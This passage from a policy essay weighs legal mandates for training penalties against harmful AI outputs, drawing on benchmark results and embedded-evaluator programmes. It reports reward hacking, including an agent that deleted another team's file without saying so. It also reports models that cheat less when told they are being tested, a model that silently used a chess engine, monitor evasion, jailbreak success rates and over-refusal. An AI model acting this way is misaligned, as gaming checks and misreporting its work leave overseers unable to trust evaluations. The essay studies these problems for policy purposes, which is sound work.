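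This argument is stronger the more a developer gains by skipping the penalty. If good methods keep the safety tax close to zero, the gain is small and competition is a weak reason for a rule. Avoiding over-refusal is probably a bigger incentive to skip the penalty, because a customer whose harmless request is declined can switch to a less cautious model the same day. A rule that made every model refuse more would protect careful developers from losing customers this way, but it would also weaken their incentive to refuse less.

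The third argument is that the effect of a penalty stays in the weights when someone removes the filters around a model. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of the AI security company Gray Swan, made a similar point in an interview with TechCrunch, reported in Ukrainian in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). He said that anyone who hosts an open-weight model for their own staff or customers wants to know that it has reasonable alignment built in by default. This is a good argument for using penalties to protect people from careless deployment. It is weaker when an attacker can fine-tune the model, especially if the penalty consisted only of refusal training. For a model that only its developer can run, the argument matters mainly if someone steals the weights.

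Kolter hopes public test results will start a "race to the top" in which developers compete on safety as well as capability, but does not conclude that the law should require alignment.

### Do developers do this anyway?

The rule would add little but paperwork if every large developer already penalised harmful outputs effectively. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, gives some evidence on whether they do. One of its benchmarks measures reward hacking by 20 models in 25 scenarios. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. The table shows how often some of the models cheated.

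| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | Various | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
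| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The ranking near the top is uncertain. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, and models that tie here can differ in other scenarios. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports average cheating rates of about 10% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 30% for Claude Opus 5.5 on a benchmark still in development. But the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be noise, so developers left to themselves do not all achieve similar results.

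Developers with poor results may still have used a penalty. Gray Swan measures behaviour, not training methods, and Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%. Google may have penalised cheating in Gemini 3.8 Flash but used an inaccurate monitor or too small a weight. If so, a law requiring a penalty would have changed nothing. The tracker is therefore better evidence for setting a maximum rate of harmful behaviour than for requiring a particular training method.

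Cheating on a task is also milder than most of the harms a legislature would list. The gaps between models are narrower in Gray Swan's tests of requests for help with weapons. A single attempt to get past GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards works 1.4% of the time for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons, compared with 5.7% and 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made ten would get help with a biological weapon at least once about 25% of the time from Astra and 47% from Neon. These rates may reflect filters as well as training. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material an agent reads.

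Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and keeps its test items private, so developers can't train on them. But it also sells private evaluations to AI developers, so a regulator that relied on its scores would need a second source.

### Whose morals the law would enforce

A government that writes the list of harms has to decide which kinds of lawful text are bad enough to train away. No named critic in the current debate makes exactly this objection, but the worry is realistic, since China's standard covers some political speech. Under a law against a particular statement, a court judges the statement after someone has made it, and the speaker can defend it. A training penalty makes the statement less likely to appear for every user of the model, and users who never see it have nothing to appeal against.

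Supporters can reply that a model will reflect somebody's morals with or without a mandate. Developers already choose them, and voters can remove a legislature but not a company's policy team. A legislature could also limit the list of penalized outputs to little beyond weapons of mass destruction and child sexual abuse material. This reply answers the objection fairly well for those harms, but it works much less well for hate speech or disinformation, because people disagree about what belongs in the category and classifiers have suppressed harmless text about minority groups.

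### Techniques that go out of date

The Carnegie report *Trust but Verify* describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. Acting too early may entrench ineffective policies, and waiting may leave people exposed to serious risks. The report favours California's approach, which produces evidence for later laws.

Research on reward hacking shows how quickly a technique named in a law can become outdated. In October 2026, Hu and colleagues proposed GRAFT as an alternative to penalties. When a monitor detects cheating, the model still learns from it, but GRAFT confines that learning to a designated set of parameters, which the developer deletes after training. In experiments with small models and simple monitors, deleting those parameters could also prevent cheating that the monitors had missed. A law that required developers to reduce the reward for every detected cheat would have prohibited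 GRAFT, which may turn out to be better than penalties.

Some effective measures don't involve training. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek on tasks with tempting shortcuts. Closing the loopholes in the tasks cut cheating by 88% in relative terms, and the models completed just as many tasks. Instructions also help, but less reliably. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on cybersecurity challenges. Strict instructions not to cheat lowered the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more with the instructions.

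A legislature can avoid naming a technique by requiring developers to change training in some way that makes the listed outputs less likely, and a standards body can keep a current list of examples. GRAFT would then comply, but so would a penalty with almost no effect, unless the law also sets a minimum effect. Neither this wording nor one that names a technique gives a developer credit for safer tasks or better instructions. That is reasonable for open-weight models, whose users can discard both, but hard to justify for a model that runs only on the developer's own servers.

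### Compliance without safety

A developer that has met a legal requirement will probably describe its model as safe, and customers may believe it, but the model could still misbehave on harder tasks than the regulator tested. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks, and so would have passed a regulator's test based on them, cheated more on harder versions. This suggests that their training suppressed cheating only when they could solve the task honestly.

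Legally requiring penalties could make matters worse, because developers would have to use a monitor even if the only one available were poor, and the model may learn to evade it.

Supporters of a requirement reply that voluntary penalties carry the same risk of false assurance, which does damage mainly when it leads people to drop other safeguards. A law can require developers to keep monitoring deployed models and to publish what their tests did not cover. This reply seems right but incomplete. It implies that a penalty alone should never earn official approval, which would make the rule less attractive to developers who wanted certainty.

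### Models that have to write harmful text

Some useful models are built to produce harmful outputs. Moderation companies need examples of abuse to train classifiers, and Zhao and colleagues' RePULSe trains a second model to find the worst replies the main model might give. A rule without exceptions could make it illegal to train such models, or to keep the less protected versions that evaluators need for comparison.

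This objection, another reconstruction, seems easy to meet. Most research models are far below any likely threshold, and a law could exempt each of the others for a stated purpose, on condition that the developer isolates it, records who uses it and doesn't connect it to ordinary work. Exempting every unreleased model would be too wide. Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that some of the most severe risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release. The problem behind the Hugging Face attack also arose well before any final version existed.

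### Moving abroad, and copying

Mike Masnick made a related argument in Techdirt in July 2026, when the US government was considering limits on open-weight models. Masnick expects such models to become basic infrastructure for software, as Linux did, and argued that American limits would guarantee that people build on foreign ones. A compulsory penalty is a lighter burden than a ban, but developers could likewise avoid it by training in a country that doesn't require one.

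A legislature can limit this by applying the requirement to any model sold or released within its territory, wherever it was trained. This reaches companies that would lose customers by not complying, but it does not stop anyone from downloading open weights from abroad.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is harder to deal with. By the usual rule of thumb, training a model with 30 billion parameters on a trillion tokens takes about $1.8\times10^{23}$ operations, less than a fiftieth of the EU threshold. If the stronger model was trained without a penalty, the copy could learn its harmful behaviour without being covered by the law. Masnick thinks distilled models will usually be weaker than the originals and some way behind them, which limits the damage at the frontier. Their weakness matters less for harms such as racist abuse, which even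 a weak model can produce.

### Compute as a stand-in for harm

The amount of computing used in training does little to predict many of the most common harms. A small image model can produce sexual images of real people, and El and Zou found invented facts in the output of models with 8 billion parameters. The threshold also misses later changes to a model, because fine-tuning that removes its refusals takes almost no computing by comparison. The threshold works better for dangers that depend on advanced capability, such as original weapons research or long cyberattacks, though better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computing.

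One practical advantage of compute is that a developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody can yet measure the model's harmfulness. This matters because a rule about training has to apply before training is over. A compute threshold can therefore serve as a first screen for which projects have to keep records and undergo tests. But it is a poor basis for assuming that all projects above it need the same penalty and those below it need none.

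### One developer under four kinds of law

A hypothetical case illustrates the choice between forms of regulation. A company trains a model above the threshold, then fine-tunes it to be more helpful using answers from another company's chatbot. It does not add, remove or score anything for safety, but the answers include refusals, so the new model learns to refuse as well. An independent tester sends it 3,000 harmful requests and gets no harmful replies.

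| Form of law | Does the company comply? | What it has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Required method | No | Add a penalty, even if the tests show no benefit |
| Required result | Yes, if the limit is no stricter than the test can show | Keep passing as the tests change |
| Disclosure | Yes, if it admits that it did no safety training | Publish its methods and results accurately |
| Liability | Nothing to comply with in advance | Pay if the model causes harm and a court holds it responsible |

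If penalties were required, the company could comply by calling the copied refusals its penalty, without changing the model. If a regulator rejected this and insisted on new training, the result would probably be a few more refusals of harmless requests and no measurable gain in safety.

A rule that requires a result is sensible for the company, but it must define that result exactly. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, asked GPT-6 Astra to play chess in a test of its "ability", with a chess engine available on the computer. The model used the engine in all 20 games and never mentioned this in its final answer. When Hoang added that "ability" meant the model's own thinking, it did not use the engine in any of five attempts. An inspector could have recorded a violation rate of 100% or 0% for the same model. Definitions of harm are at least as open to dispute.

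Disclosure costs the least and leaves the decision to customers. Its weakness is that companies write their own promises. Forlini reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accuses OpenAI of breaking California's law by not publishing risk ratings that its own framework promises. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, said of the companies that it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are". OpenAI says it is confident that it complies, and it did publish evaluations under a different internal framework. Even when a company publishes what it promised, the public may get a less worrying account than the evaluators do. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic said in its public August risk report that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, but said in the private version that it was plausible AI had more than doubled it.

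Liability makes developers pay for the harm they cause, in line with the economic argument, and lets them choose the cheapest way to avoid it. It works best when the harm has an identifiable victim and a clear cause. Someone misled by one of a million false posts is unlikely to sue. Liability is also inadequate for very large harms. A company with $2 billion in assets that caused $50 billion in damage could pay at most 4% of it, so the threat of a lawsuit would give it far too little reason to prevent a catastrophe.

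A required result seems the best of the four options for harms that an inspector can test for. The case for requiring a method is stronger where testing can't give enough assurance. By the 3/*n* rule, 3,000 clean replies show only that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, and a rate close to that would be far too high for help with a biological weapon. Showing a rate below one in a million would take about three million clean replies. A record that the developer removed pathogen protocols from the pretraining data is a different kind of evidence, which the company in the example couldn't offer. A law could therefore require a penalty by default for a few extreme harms and let developers use another method if they showed that it worked at least as well.

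### What an inspector could check

To check a required method, an inspector needs the training records. These include the filtering rules, the number of documents removed, the safety examples, the code that calculates the reward and the value of λ. Saved copies of the model from before and after safety training would show whether the penalty had any effect. Developers are unlikely to publish all this. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists training information among the things the company can't share publicly because they may be commercially sensitive or useful to attackers. The inspector would therefore need confidential access.

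A rule that requires a result needs tests that the developer hasn't seen and, preferably, that the model can't recognise. In peralice's experiment, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs on a task built to tempt it, but in only 7% when the prompt stated that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls the result tentative, as it comes from a couple of days' work on one task. An inspector could still easily copy the method by running each test with and without a statement that it belongs to a benchmark, and treating a large gap between the two rates as a warning.

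The measured rate of cheating also depends on how the inspector counts it. Kouremetis found cheating in 37.1% of successful attempts when the models had no instructions against it, whereas earlier audits of similar tests had found it in 0.3% of all logs and 3.4% of successful attempts. The audits covered different models, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but the detection method could easily make a large difference. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), counts an action as cheating if it goes outside the task's scope or breaks an explicit rule. The institute uses a language model as a monitor to find such actions and checks the monitor against examples that people identified. Because the monitor can miss some cases, the institute treats its figures as lower bounds. If a monitor catches 80% of cases, raises no false alarms and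 finds cheating in 2% of runs, the true rate is about 2.5%.

Checking a company's disclosures means comparing what it publishes with its internal documents, as METR, a nonprofit evaluator, did with the two versions of Anthropic's report. To determine liability after an incident, investigators need to reconstruct what happened, so a law would have to make developers keep logs and old versions of their models. In July 2026 METR published a note on the questions that outside investigators should answer after such incidents and the access they might need.

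### Evaluators inside the companies

All of these checks are easier for someone who works inside the company. Under Amodei's pledge, quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), resident evaluators would help assess "training pipelines and processes" as well as finished models. An inspector of training-time penalties would do similar work.

Anthropic announced the first such arrangement in October 2026. METR's team has company equipment and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto the team's conclusions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Two of them have described their terms, Apollo Research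 in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Evaluator | Team or duration | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Risks, with access similar to an employee's | Anthropic can require some redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models try to undermine their own alignment or controls, and whether training encourages it | Access within an agreed scope |
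| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | OpenAI's alignment tests, models' unedited reasoning and records of past training runs | OpenAI decides on further access and can request redactions; no published results on internal-only models |

The access involved in these projects would provide much of what an audit of penalties on harmful outputs needs, although none of the projects is such an audit. With records of past training runs, an evaluator could take a sample of replies, grade them independently and see how often harmful ones received higher rewards. Apollo Research's question about what training encourages is even closer to what such an audit would examine.

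Critics doubt that the arrangements are strong enough. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) notes that OpenAI's pilot looks much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised, and Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that OpenAI has fallen short of the promise but welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily. Gyges argues that METR is too small and too close socially to Anthropic's staff to check the company, and that Anthropic can take back any authority METR has.

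The size of the task supports at least part of this criticism. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes an earlier METR assessment of the speed of Anthropic's research. The assessment included about fifteen interviews and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks. METR took no payment. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. A law that covered 15 developers, each with several models a year, would need many more evaluators, along with people who could see the redacted evidence on the public's behalf.

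A legal right of access would deal with Gyges's point about authority, because a company could not withdraw it. It would also be useful whatever mandate a legislature chose, even if it chose none. That makes it easier to defend at present than a compulsory training penalty, whose benefit depends on facts that only inspectors are likely to establish.

### What evidence could settle

Some of the disagreement is about values. Suppose a rule would prevent one person a year from getting serious help with a weapon but cause models to refuse ten million harmless requests. Two people could accept both numbers and still disagree about the rule. They could also disagree about whether a legislature or a company should list the harms, and about who should have to prove their case when the evidence is weak. Experiments can clarify the downsides of each choice but can't determine which choice is preferable.

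The factual disagreements are easier to resolve. One is whether developers with poor results skip penalties or apply them badly. A regulator could ask the developers of the 20 models in Gray Swan's reward-hacking test for their training records and compare the records with the models' scores. If most of the models that often cheat were trained without a penalty, the case for requiring one would be much stronger. If they were trained with penalties much like those used for the other models, the regulator should concentrate on results instead.

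It is also unclear how much a penalty adds in a model above the legal thresholds. A large developer could train two versions from the same saved copy, one with the penalty and one without, and give both to outside evaluators. The evaluators would compare harmful outputs, refusals of harmless requests and performance on long agent tasks, then fine-tune both versions on a few harmful examples to see how much of the difference remained. To test whether the penalty had trained the model to produce harmful outputs that the training monitor misses, people who did not know which version produced each output would label a sample, and the evaluators would compare the share of harmful outputs the monitor missed in each version.

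The claim that developers would move abroad will take longer to test. The EU began enforcing its duties on the most capable models in August 2026, so researchers can start recording which developers delay or withhold models there and the reasons they give. To separate the effect of the safety duties from that of privacy and copyright law, researchers may need developers' internal documents as well as their public statements.
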